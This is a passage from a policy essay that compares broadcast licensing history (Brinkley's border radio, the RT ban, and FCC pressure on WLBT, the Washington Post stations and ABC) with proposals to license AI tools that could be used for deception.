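Indonesia's block drew a faster response from X than Malaysia's license had drawn from Meta or Google in a year, but X was also under other pressure. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, and a few days later X announced worldwide limits on editing pictures of real people. The blocks may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Indonesia can fairly claim credit for the written commitment, which it could hold X to later, but the letter does not prove that Grok now refuses such requests.

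The block also stopped Indonesians from using Grok for lawful requests, which make up most of what people ask a chatbot. The loss was tolerable because it was temporary and ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots remained available. WhatsApp is much harder to replace, since people's friends and customers are on it. A threat to block a service is therefore most believable when users can easily switch, and an AI tool is usually easier to replace than a social network.

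### Nepal's ban on unregistered platforms

In late August 2025 Nepal's government gave social media companies seven days to register with the communications ministry. On September 4 it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms that had not done so, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. Although companies only had to register, the penalty for not doing so was as severe as losing a license.

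TikTok stayed online because it had registered. Nepal had banned it in November 2023 and let it return in August 2024, after it agreed to cooperate with the authorities. The ban took nine months to work. Like the Grok block, it affected only one company, and competitors took that company's users.

The ban on 26 platforms lasted four days. On September 8 thousands of mostly young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. More than 70 people died in the unrest. The protesters were also angry about corruption and the conspicuous wealth of politicians' families, which they had used the banned platforms to discuss.

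Nobody knows whether Meta or Google would have registered if the ban had lasted, because the government reversed it less than two weeks after its order. The ban cut off ordinary conversation, business and calls to relatives working abroad to enforce a paperwork requirement. It would have been a very harmful way to control deception even if the companies had complied.

### India's threat to legal immunity

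India's rules on synthetic content avoid this problem because they do not require permission to operate. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act protects a platform from liability for what users post if it meets certain duties of care. In February 2026 the government added duties for AI-generated audio, images and video that look or sound real. Platforms whose tools make such content must label it, and large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A platform that knowingly allows violations risks losing its protection.

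Losing legal protection is a more proportionate penalty than a block. It exposes the platform to lawsuits or prosecution over the content concerned without cutting users off from the service. A court, not the ministry, decides whether the protection still applies. But the penalty's force depends on the cases that follow, which may take years. The word "knowingly" also creates the same problem as in the American hoax rule, since a platform can say that it did not know a video was fake.

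The rules are stricter about removal orders. A platform now has three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful content after a court or the government orders it to. That is fast enough to matter during a riot or on the eve of an election, when a fake recording does most of its damage. But it leaves a company too little time to check whether the order is lawful, and a company that could lose its immunity by refusing has good reason to delete the post without checking. Users can lose true or satirical posts this way, and they may not learn who asked for the removal.

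## Operators beyond the license's reach

A government can enforce a license or a removal order only against someone it can reach. American radio regulators learned this from John R. Brinkley, a Kansas doctor with a diploma-mill degree. He became famous for implanting goat glands in men to restore their virility, an operation he sold for up to $750 and advertised on his own station, KFKB in Milford.

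Brinkley also prescribed by radio. Three times a day he read out letters from listeners he had never met, diagnosed their illnesses, and told them which of his numbered medicines to buy from druggists who paid him a fee. In one day's broadcasts he answered 44 people and recommended his own products to 34, according to the appeals court's opinion in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (Robb, 1931). About 91 percent of the station's income over three months came from Brinkley's hospital and the druggists' association.

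On June 13, 1930, the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, voted 3 to 2 not to renew KFKB's license. The two dissenters would have granted a probationary license if Brinkley stopped prescribing on air, according to a newspaper report quoted in the printed record of the appeal, *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, 1930). The majority found that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station for his own benefit. It did not have to prove that any medicine was worthless. The appeals court let KFKB stay on the air during the appeal, then upheld the commission in 1931.

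### Brinkley's move to Mexico

By October 1931 Brinkley was back on the air from XER, a new station in Villa Acuña, Mexico, across the Rio Grande from Del Rio, Texas. According to Braudaway's local history, *Radio XER & XERA*, Mexican officials did not mind if XER drowned out American stations, because they resented an agreement by which the United States and Canada had divided the radio channels between themselves. Accounts of the station's power differ. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1933), a trade newsletter, reported 75,000 to 100,000 watts, while Braudaway gives 500,000. Even the lowest figure is 15 times KFKB's power. An editor at *Variety* remembered hearing Brinkley clearly in Manhattan.

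The US government tried to cut Brinkley off from his transmitter. When it stopped him from crossing the bridge to Mexico, he broadcast by telephone line from a hotel in Del Rio. The government then banned sending programs abroad by telephone for broadcast back into the country, so he recorded his talks on discs and shipped them to the station.

Mexico closed Brinkley's station, XER, in early 1934. According to TIME's *Medicine*, he had overrun his airtime, broadcast only in English and advertised medical services without a Mexican license. Villagers threatened to lynch the inspector who came to close the station, and he returned with troops. But *The Roguish World of Doctor Brinkley*, a biography (Carson, 1960), reports that Brinkley was soon speaking from another Mexican station and from stations in Kansas, Missouri, Colorado, South Dakota and Iowa. The commission had refused his company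 a license, but other American licensees still sold him time. Under a new Mexican government, his own station returned in late 1935 as XERA, and he never paid Mexico's fines against XER.

XER and XERA together broadcast to American listeners for more than seven and a half years. Carson estimates that Brinkley treated about 16,000 patients in Del Rio between October 1933 and January 1938. A later federal fraud complaint multiplied the same number by $750 to get $12 million in fees. That total is probably too high, because Brinkley also sold cheaper treatments, but he put his gross income for 1937 at $1.1 million. For $100, he sold six small bottles of what was essentially dyed water.

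### What finally stopped him

Brinkley's radio station and medical business ended separately. In 1938 Morris Fishbein, a magazine editor at the American Medical Association, called Brinkley a charlatan in print. Brinkley sued him for libel and lost. In *Brinkley v. Fishbein* (Foster, 1940), the federal appeals court held that Brinkley's own testimony was enough to support an honest opinion that he was a "charlatan and quack".

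Former patients then sued Brinkley, filing more than a dozen suits between spring and fall of 1940 by Carson's count. The government also claimed $200,000 in back taxes. Brinkley had already been moving property to his wife and son, and he declared bankruptcy in January 1941. His lawyer said his income had fallen from $1 million a year to nothing, but the lawyer was defending him against those suits and had reason to make him sound poor.

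XERA was still on the air, and Brinkley was now using it to sell a $395 course for aircraft mechanics. He urged young men to pay $25 in advance and hinted that the course would keep them out of the army. Better Business Bureaus received complaints that the school did not refund the money.

The station closed because of a 1937 agreement in Havana, in which the United States, Canada, Mexico and Cuba decided to reorganize their radio channels. Lobbyists for the border stations delayed the change for more than three years. The new allocations took effect on March 29, 1941, and Mexico removed XERA from its list of stations and had soldiers tear it down. In return, the United States cleared six frequencies for Mexico, which addressed the complaint that had made Mexico willing to host Brinkley. His former associates opened a weaker station in the same town in 1947, and it sold weight-loss pills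 and cures for gum disease.

The commission had stopped a licensee within a year of its vote, but Brinkley's deception lasted about another decade. Refusing him a license raised his costs. The telephone line from Kansas cost about $10,000 a month, and keeping the Mexican permit cost about $100,000 a year. Brinkley could afford this because he earned over a million dollars a year, but a smaller swindler probably could not have.

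American authorities could have reached other parts of Brinkley's scheme much sooner. Patients came to a hospital in Texas, and many orders came by mail. In his article, Fishbein urged the Post Office to act against Brinkley, as doctors had demanded for years. The Post Office filed a fraud complaint only in 1941, after the station had gone off the air, and Brinkley died the next year before his trial.

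### RT's audience after the European ban

The internet has made it far cheaper to operate beyond a licensing authority's reach, as Brinkley did. In March 2022, the month Britain revoked RT's license, the European Union banned RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. The ban covered broadcasting, websites, social media and search engines.

Sputnik's French service stopped publishing on its website within days of the ban, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that tracks foreign propaganda. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2025) compared users' posts before and after the ban in a sample of 677,780 tweets and found that the ban reduced pro-Russian slant. In an earlier version of the paper, the reduction among users who had interacted with the banned outlets disappeared within about two weeks, and other pro-Russian accounts seem to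 have posted more to make up for the loss.

RT meanwhile found new ways to reach European audiences. In *RT Articles are Finding their Way to European Audiences*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, traced RT articles about Ukrainian refugees to four types of website, including mirror sites (exact copies of a website at another address) and new domain names that led to RT's own servers. RT and Sputnik also used their official social media accounts to send followers to the latest working links, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can*.

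Three years after the ban, ISD checked 58 web domains tied to 26 sanctioned organizations, and RBC-Ukraine's *Russian media still reach EU audiences* (2025) reports that 76 percent remained accessible. Internet providers usually block a site by refusing to look up its address, so a user who gets addresses from another company, such as Cloudflare, avoids the block without necessarily trying to. ISD's *Holding the line* found that five domains had more than 50,000 visitors a month in Germany, including three with hundreds of thousands. Only one domain passed 50,000 in France, and none did anywhere else.

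Those audiences are small for countries of that size, but they do not show how much the ban reduced RT's reach. Measuring the reduction would require the same count from before March 2022, and would have to include people who read RT's articles on other sites. The ban seems to have removed most casual readers and left the committed ones, who may matter more. *Blocking the information war*, a study of fringe political communities, describes those communities as the main audience for Russian propaganda in Europe.

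### Open-weight models

Brinkley needed a transmitter large enough for soldiers to find, and RT's mirrors have web addresses, but an AI model can run without either. A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. If the developer publishes them, the model is called "open-weight", and anyone can download the file and run it on their own computer or a rented one. Smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer, though the largest need expensive hardware.

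Licensing deployers depends on having a company between the model and the user, but people who download a model can run it themselves. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can undo that training and switch off software that marks the output. The developer cannot recall copies that people already have.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) from benchmark scores published by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. These general benchmarks do not measure how convincingly a model can clone a voice. The exact gap matters little for deception, because the tools of early 2024 could already imitate President Biden over the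 telephone. If Congress refused to license open-weight models, people could still download Chinese ones, much as Americans could still tune in to Villa Acuña.

### Which tools deceivers use

Some deceivers use mainstream services even though they could avoid them. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since February 2024, including influence campaigns and scams. Kramer's acquaintance made the fake Biden recording with a commercial voice generator. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, another mainstream service, over images it generated.

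In March 2025 Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, tried voice-cloning products from six companies. Four of the companies, including ElevenLabs and Speechify, had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone's voice without consent.

Better-organized deceivers have started to move away from AI companies' services. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2025) described a Russian network of fake news sites that had added at least 200 sites since March 2025. Instead of relying on Western AI companies, the network generated its articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on servers it controlled. A license for deployers would not have affected the network.

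The evidence on Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, is less clear. Check First and Reset Tech, two groups that study online manipulation, found in 2025 that its output had grown from 230 items in about a year to 587 in eight months, largely because of AI. They linked some of its images to Flux, a generator whose German developer publishes the weights of some versions and sells access to other versions. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of version the campaign used.

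No source gives the share of deceptive content that comes from each kind of tool. OpenAI can count only the people it catches on its own service, and researchers notice self-hosted models mainly when an operator is careless. The known cases suggest that opportunists use whatever is convenient, while state-backed groups can run their own models.

### Reaching people who have no license

Someone who runs an open-weight model still depends on other companies. They need an app store to sell an app, a way to take payments if they charge, and hosting if they run a website. A fake also has to appear somewhere people will see it. These companies are easier to find than the operator. Most of the recent evidence about them comes from sexual deepfakes, but the commercial arrangements are similar for other deceptive content.

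App stores have strong powers but use them unevenly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found dozens of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people in photographs, although both companies forbid such apps. Apple and Google removed some of them after the group published its findings. A license number would at least give the stores something simple to check, as Huawei's store does in China. This check would not affect websites or people who run a model at home.

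Payment companies can change a business's behavior within weeks, but the content it bans may remain available elsewhere. In May 2025, pressure from its card processor led Civitai, a site where users share image models, to ban models designed to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models.

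Pressure from payment companies can also remove lawful material. In July 2025, after complaints from card companies' partners, the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. No regulator had found any of the games illegal, and the developers had no hearing beforehand.

Losing a host can do more damage to a site that has not kept proper backups. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for pornographic deepfakes, closed in May 2025, blaming data loss and a service provider's withdrawal of support. Other sites remain easy to find. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, examined 85 "nudify" sites that year and found that 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A regulator would therefore have only a few large American firms to approach, but a site that loses one host can usually rent another abroad, as RT's mirrors did.

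The platform where a fake appears is the only one of these companies that the deceiver cannot replace without losing the audience. A scammer can switch hosts, but a campaign aimed at Ohio voters has to appear on platforms those voters use. Platforms cannot rely on provenance marks, since a self-hosted model may not add them. Whatever tool made the content, they can still act on reports from the person impersonated or from an election office, check the identity of advertisers, and look for groups of accounts that post together.

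### Whether extra effort puts people off

Supporters of licensing can accept all this and still argue that requiring more effort will deter casual offenders. Few people who want to fake a neighbor's voice will set up a model on their own machine, just as few Germans went looking for RT's mirrors.

The effect of licensing depends on how many deceivers are casual and how many would switch tools. As an invented example, suppose that 80 percent of deceptive items come from services that a license would cover, that safeguards block three quarters of those, and that a third of the blocked users succeed with an unlicensed tool instead. Deceptive items would fall by 40 percent. If the covered services produced only 30 percent of the items, the total would fall by only 15 percent.

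The evidence supports a modest version of the argument. A consent check would have made the fake Biden recording harder to produce, and traffic figures indicate that most of RT's occasional readers did not follow it to new addresses. But CopyCop had the money and skill to run its own models, and unpaid enthusiasts moved banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face, which suggests that this did not take much effort.

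Counting items also gives every fake equal weight, regardless of the harm it does. A license would probably stop many pranks and some opportunistic fraud, but a well-funded campaign shortly before an election could do more damage than all of those together, and it is the least likely to need a licensed tool.

Operating outside the license is also getting easier. Brinkley had to build a radio station in another country, but free programs can now clone a voice on a home computer from a short recording. As these programs become easier to install, safeguards on licensed services will deter fewer people.

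## Keeping the licensing power from being captured

A license gives a government little power over people who run their own models but a great deal over companies that obey the law, and officials can use that power for purposes unrelated to deception. Capture is the use of a regulator's power to benefit someone other than the public. The FCC's history includes both industry capture, in which regulated companies benefit from lenient treatment or protection from competitors, and political capture, in which politicians use the regulator to reward allies and punish critics.

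### The FCC's closeness to broadcasters

The crudest cases date from the FCC's early television years. Commissioner Richard Mack resigned in 1958 after a congressional inquiry found that he had accepted money from a friend who was lobbying for National Airlines. The airline had won a Miami television license with Mack's vote, and the FCC later took the license back. In 1960, FCC chairman John Doerfer resigned after vacationing on the yacht of George Storer, whose company owned radio and television stations.

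People who worked at the agency later described a more ordinary closeness between commissioners and broadcasters. William Ray, who ran the division that handled complaints against stations in the 1960s and 1970s, repeatedly criticizes commissioners in *FCC: The Ups and Downs of Radio-TV Regulation* (1990) for being too lenient with stations his staff had caught breaking the rules. The FCC hired Barry Cole as a consultant on license renewals in the early 1970s. *Reluctant Regulators* (1978), which he wrote with the journalist Mal Oettinger, describes an agency that approved renewals in bulk and whose commissioners dealt constantly with broadcasters and their lawyers but seldom with viewers.

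Ray was not a neutral witness, because he had lost many of these arguments, and a high renewal rate could also mean that most stations behaved well. The case of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, is better evidence because a court examined how the FCC treated a station that had not behaved well.

### How viewers won a hearing

About 45 percent of the people in WLBT's main service area were Black, and the station was openly hostile to the civil rights movement. In 1955 it cut off a network interview with Thurgood Marshall, then a civil rights lawyer, and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. In 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers monitor WLBT for a week, then petitioned the FCC not to renew the station's license.

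The FCC ruled that viewers had no right to take part in WLBT's license renewal. At the time it heard only from people with a financial stake, such as rival stations, or from those who suffered electrical interference. It renewed the license for one year without a hearing. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that responsible representatives of the audience could intervene and ordered a hearing. After the hearing, the FCC renewed the license in 1968 for the full three years.

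The church went back to court, and in 1969 the judges found that the FCC's hearing examiner had shown "a curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee." They canceled the renewal themselves and told the agency to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group took over the station in 1971, seven years after the petition.

The FCC twice renewed WLBT's license despite strong evidence against the station. Without the church's petition and two court rulings, the owner would have kept the license. Those rulings are why viewers can file petitions to deny today. But the courts could not limit that right to people with good motives, and political groups have used it too.

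### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

Richard Nixon saw license renewals as a way to hurt a newspaper. On September 15, 1972, while *The Washington Post* was reporting on the Watergate break-in, his taping system recorded him telling aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its television stations needed their licenses renewed. That December, Clay Whitehead, who directed the White House's telecommunications office, proposed longer licenses for local stations but also wanted to hold them responsible for bias in the network news they carried.

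Around the same time, four groups challenged the licenses of the *Post*'s two Florida stations, in Jacksonville and Miami. Some of the challengers had ties to Nixon, though the evidence that the White House organized them is circumstantial. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that no other Florida station faced a challenge that year. By her account, the company's share price fell from $38 to about $17, and it spent more than $1 million defending the licenses. The whole stock market fell in 1973, so the challenges explain only part of the drop in share price. The stations kept their licenses, and the *Post* continued reporting on Watergate.

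During Nixon's presidency, the FCC let rivals apply for a station's license whenever it came up for renewal. Congress ended this in 1996, when it also made renewal nearly automatic. Critics of industry capture can fairly say the change favored broadcasters, but it also ended the kind of challenge that Nixon's friends had brought. Any rule that makes it harder for a president to take away a good station's license will also make it harder for viewers to get a bad station's license taken away, however the rule is worded.

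### The CBS complaint and the threat over Kimmel

In the fall of 2024 the Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm, filed FCC complaints against stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC over their coverage of the presidential election. FCC staff dismissed all three on January 16, 2025, along with a petition against Fox 29 in Philadelphia. Brendan Carr became chairman four days later. On January 22 the agency reopened the complaints against the ABC, CBS and NBC stations but not the petition against Fox 29.

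The CBS complaint alleged news distortion because "60 Minutes" and another CBS program had aired different parts of an answer by Kamala Harris. The FCC demanded and published the full transcript, which showed that both clips came from the same answer. Meanwhile, CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's consent to transfer its station licenses in a merger with Skydance, a film company. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the interview. About three weeks later the FCC approved the merger, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS.

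The FCC had leverage over CBS without ever finding that the network had distorted anything, because a company waiting for approval of a multibillion-dollar merger has reason to settle whatever the regulator is unhappy about. Licensing leverage is strongest when a company is buying or selling, so safeguards that cover only license renewals would still let a regulator apply this pressure during a deal.

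The threat against ABC was more direct. In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC late-night host, criticized how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On September 17 Carr said on a podcast that companies could find ways to "take action on Kimmel" or there would be more work for the FCC. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. ABC suspended the show hours later and announced Kimmel's return on September 22.

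ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its later lawsuit, says that the network "exercised its editorial judgment" in suspending the show. It does not blame the FCC, though many people remember the suspension as the clearest case of a broadcaster giving in. ABC's lawyers may have wanted to avoid admitting that a threat had worked, or ABC may have had its own reasons for the suspension, since the owners of many affiliated stations were also refusing to carry the show.

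In June 2026 the FCC dismissed a petition from eleven former officials to repeal its news distortion policy. The agency hardly ever applied the policy, but keeping it meant that any viewer or political group could still file a complaint under it, and the chairman could leave that complaint open for as long as he liked. The complaint against ABC's Philadelphia station was still pending in August 2026, 19 months after Carr's FCC reopened it.

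### The early review of ABC's licenses

On April 23, 2026, in a skit mocking the White House Correspondents' Dinner, Kimmel joked on air that Melania Trump had a glow "like an expectant widow". Two days later there was a shooting at the dinner. On April 27 the president demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office, ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for license renewal within 30 days. Their licenses were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. The agency had not used its power to demand early renewal in more than half a century, and it had never used it on all of a network's stations at once.

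The two-page order cited possible "unlawful discrimination", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). FCC rules forbid stations to discriminate in employment, and Carr suspected that the diversity programs at Disney, ABC's owner, had done so. He had a fair point about timing, because the FCC had been investigating Disney's hiring since March 2025, more than a year before the widow joke. In court the agency argued that an injunction "would only hobble" its efforts to resolve serious allegations, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

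Other facts do not fit this explanation well. ABC says it had handed over more than 13,000 pages in response to over 600 requests, across the hiring investigation and a second one into its daytime talk show "The View". Carr told Congress that Disney's answers were deficient, but the order did not explain why early renewal would produce better ones. The order also said the review would check whether ABC was meeting its public interest obligations "more broadly", so the review could extend to programming.

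ABC did not broadcast the president's evening address of July 16, just as the networks had skipped speeches by Presidents Obama and Biden. During the address, Trump said that ABC and NBC should lose their licenses for not airing it. FCC Chairman Carr then said that the agency would consider ABC's decision in its license review.

When Disney and ABC sued the FCC on August 18, the public had already sent the agency 153,318 comments on the license renewals, about 95 percent of them favorable (TV Tech, *ABC Files First Amendment Lawsuit Against FCC*). The FCC replied that the dispute belonged in an appeals court (NewscastStudio, *FCC asks judge to dismiss Disney lawsuit over ABC license reviews*, 2026). Carr said that nobody had yet decided anything about the renewals (Hearn, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*, 2026).

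### What ABC changed on air

ABC's lawyers told the court that government pressure had already changed its programs. The first three examples below come from ABC's complaint, and the fourth comes from NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

| Program | What ABC did | What it would otherwise have done |
|---|---|---|
| President's address, July 16, 2026 | Streamed it live on ABC News Live | Not streamed it |
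| "The View", bookings | Had no candidates for office on after February 2026, and stopped considering several | Chosen guests by newsworthiness, audience interest and schedule |
| "The View", clips | Left out some footage that might count as a candidate's appearance | Aired the footage |
| Kimmel's show | Put an interview with James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube | Aired it on television |

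The changes to "The View" followed a separate FCC inquiry. A station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer equal time to the others, but news interviews are exempt, and FCC staff ruled in 2002 that "The View" qualified. In February 2026, after Talarico appeared on the program, the agency began to question the exemption. It later demanded two years of internal messages about candidates from the program's staff and a list of the hosts' political donations.

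ABC had an interest in describing its decisions as forced, because it had to show harm. But some of the harm is easy to check, since viewers could see that no candidates came on "The View" during an election year. The effect also had limits, as ABC brought Kimmel back, declined to put the president's address on its main channel, and sued its regulator.

Smaller broadcasters may have given in to pressure more easily. The complaint cites an Associated Press report about KCBS, a San Francisco radio station that the FCC investigated for reporting the whereabouts of immigration agents. The station demoted an anchor and cut back its political programming.

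### The injunction

On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington ordered the FCC to stop the early review. She found that ABC would probably win its claim that the agency was retaliating against it for protected speech, and wrote that this was "not a close case."

The judge relied mostly on what officials had said in public. According to NPR, she counted eleven times in two years that the president had called for ABC to lose its licenses, and concluded that Carr had treated these calls as "marching orders". She also noted that Disney had answered every question in the diversity investigation, which undercut the stated reason for the review. Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026) quotes her view that losing a license is an "existential" penalty, so starting the process early was enough to frighten a broadcaster of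 ordinary firmness, even though the FCC had not refused a renewal.

AliKhan granted only part of what ABC asked for. Kunzelman and Bedayn, in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, report that she refused to bar the agency from making informal threats because ABC had not specified which future threats it meant. Her ruling therefore did not stop Carr from repeating his remarks about Kimmel on a podcast.

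An FCC spokesperson called the ruling wrong on the facts and the law. Two days later Carr told CNBC that the agency would "continue" to pursue ABC, according to DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026). That could mean an appeal, but news coverage through the end of November reported none.

Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, said the decision showed that the FCC was "a paper tiger" whose threats fail when challenged (quoted in Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She was encouraging other broadcasters to resist, and she may be right about how lawsuits would turn out. But the threat had already worked on "The View" for nine months before the decision.

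### Why the threat changed speech but not deception

ABC altered lawful political programs even though the FCC revoked none of its licenses and held no hearing. Yet decades of rules against hoaxes and distorted news, under the same licenses, produced eight findings of distortion and no clear evidence that broadcasters became more honest, an uncomfortable contrast for anyone designing an AI license.

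It also seems to contradict the earlier conclusion that a penalty as severe as revocation is too unlikely to deter much. But the FCC can open a review without proving anything, whereas it has to prove a hoax before it can punish one. A review costs the company money and causes worry even if the company wins.

Suppose, with invented figures, that interviewing a Senate candidate earns a program $50,000 more than whatever would replace it. The network's lawyers think the interview adds a 1-in-200 chance of a license hearing, which would cost $20 million to fight. The expected cost is $100,000, so the network drops the interview even though it is sure it would win the hearing.

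A company planning a deception has different incentives. A rigged contest or a paid story presented as news brings in money or saves trouble, and the company can hide it, so the regulator will probably never find out. Political speech is easy to detect because it is public. A joke about the president reaches millions of people, and he may be watching. A company also loses little by giving up a small amount of political speech.

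The official also has to make clear what he wants. Carr did not have to write a rule against jokes, because the president had named the comedian. A regulator who wanted stations to check their facts more carefully would have a much harder time conveying this in a threat.

These incentives would be at least as strong in AI. A company can make a chatbot refuse to discuss a politician by adding a line to its system prompt, at almost no cost. Users may never learn why the chatbot changed the subject, whereas viewers noticed when Kimmel went off the air. Preventing the same company's voice generator from impersonating people requires engineers and customer checks, and it reduces sales. If a regulator wanted both, the company could meet the first demand in an afternoon, but the second would take much longer.

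### How AI companies influence their regulators

A licensing system for AI companies would also need protection from the industry. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said companies influence regulation by setting the agenda, or shaping which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. Most of the experts worried that this influence would lead to weak rules or none.

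The interviews show what experts believe, not how much any law changed. One documented episode gives more direct evidence. In June 2023 *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, while they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category with strict duties. The draft that the European Parliament later approved did not classify them that way. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, so OpenAI cannot be given sole credit, and lawmakers did add other duties for general-purpose models. Still, OpenAI's chief executive was asking the US Senate for a licensing agency at about the time his company's arguments were helping to soften the European rules.

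Control over information is the most important way companies could capture an AI licensing regulator. The regulator would depend on companies for its evidence and often for employees who understood the systems, and many of its experts would come from the companies or hope to work there next. If the companies also helped write the list of deceptive requests that every deployer must block, the list would tend to contain the requests their systems already blocked.

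The WLBT case suggests that letting people outside the industry force a decision could guard against capture. An election office could petition the regulator about a chatbot that keeps getting the office's deadline wrong, as could a woman whose voice a generator has cloned. The regulator would have to answer with reasons by a fixed date. Publishing each company's audit results would help petitioners know what to ask. Petitions should have to identify a particular output or a missing safeguard. Otherwise, anybody could use them to complain about a chatbot's politics, much as the Center for American Rights complained about the networks.

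### Governments that object to what chatbots say

Such complaints already exist, even without licenses. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records about how the companies designed their products and suggested that the answers, though opinions, might break the state's law against deceiving customers. Microsoft got a letter although its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

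The same month, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The government is entitled to choose what it buys, and the order did not regulate the products that companies sell to the public. But a developer that trains one model for all its customers may find it simplest to make that model meet the government's preferences.

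Governments abroad have gone further. Also in July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's output after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. India came closest to licensing. In early 2024, a minister objected to an answer by Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Within days, on March 1, the government advised platforms to get its permission before offering AI models that were still unreliable. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later after startups and investors protested.

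None of these governments could threaten to withdraw an AI license, and the American companies could ignore Bailey's letter at modest risk. Licensing would have raised that risk, because an official who disliked an answer could have asked for the company's logs, questioned whether its safeguards were adequate and delayed its renewal, all without mentioning the answer.

### Which safeguards protected ABC

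The law gave ABC several protections that a legislature might copy into an AI license. Most of them failed.

The hoax rule and the four tests for news distortion are narrow enough that the FCC could not easily have punished Kimmel under either. The agency relied instead on its employment rules and the public interest standard. The employment rules are also narrow, and they have nothing to do with speech, which made them a good pretext. An AI license would therefore need a closed list of grounds for opening a review, with no general clause. TechFreedom's *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) made a similar argument about the FCC: if it had evidence of discrimination, it could bring an ordinary enforcement case, and if it had a theory of the public interest, it could propose a rule and defend it in court.

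**Fixed terms.** An eight-year license is supposed to spare a station from having to please each new administration, but this protection depended on the FCC's restraint because its own regulations let it call for renewal early. ABC's lawyers pointed out that the agency may not grant a renewal more than 30 days before a license expires but can refuse one earlier, so an early review could bring ABC only refusal or delay. FCC staff changed the expiration dates in the agency's database to make the early applications fit, then changed them back, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Returns ABC TV Licenses to Original Dates After Mixup* (2026). A fixed term gives a station little protection unless the statute itself forbids early review except for listed violations.

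**Independent commissioners.** By law no more than three of the FCC's five members may belong to the president's party. In 2026 two seats were empty and Gomez was outnumbered two to one, though this hardly mattered because the staff issued the April order without a commission vote. Carr had also told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the FCC was not an independent agency, and the word "independent" was removed from the agency's website that day. Gomez energetically publicized what was happening but couldn't stop it. She would have had some power if the agency had needed a commission vote, with at least one vote from the minority party, to open a review. That rule would also let one member protect a company that deserved investigation.

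The order's few sentences of explanation did not restrain anyone. ABC won by citing reasons that officials had given elsewhere, in posts, podcasts and interviews. ABC was lucky to have this evidence, because a more discreet chairman could have ordered the same review and left a judge with nothing to compare the order's explanation to. An AI regulator should have to log its contacts with the White House and other politicians about any licensee, and disclose them when it opens a review. Officials who want to hide such contacts may not log them, but they would then be breaking a rule that a court could enforce.

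**Court review should be quick.** It was the safeguard that worked, but it was slow. On August 20 AliKhan refused ABC's request to hold a hearing within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*. She ruled 99 days after ABC sued and nearly seven months after the order. The midterm elections had taken place three weeks earlier, so no ruling could restore the interviews candidates had missed. ABC also had Disney's money, whereas a local station or a small company with a voice generator might have settled long before November.

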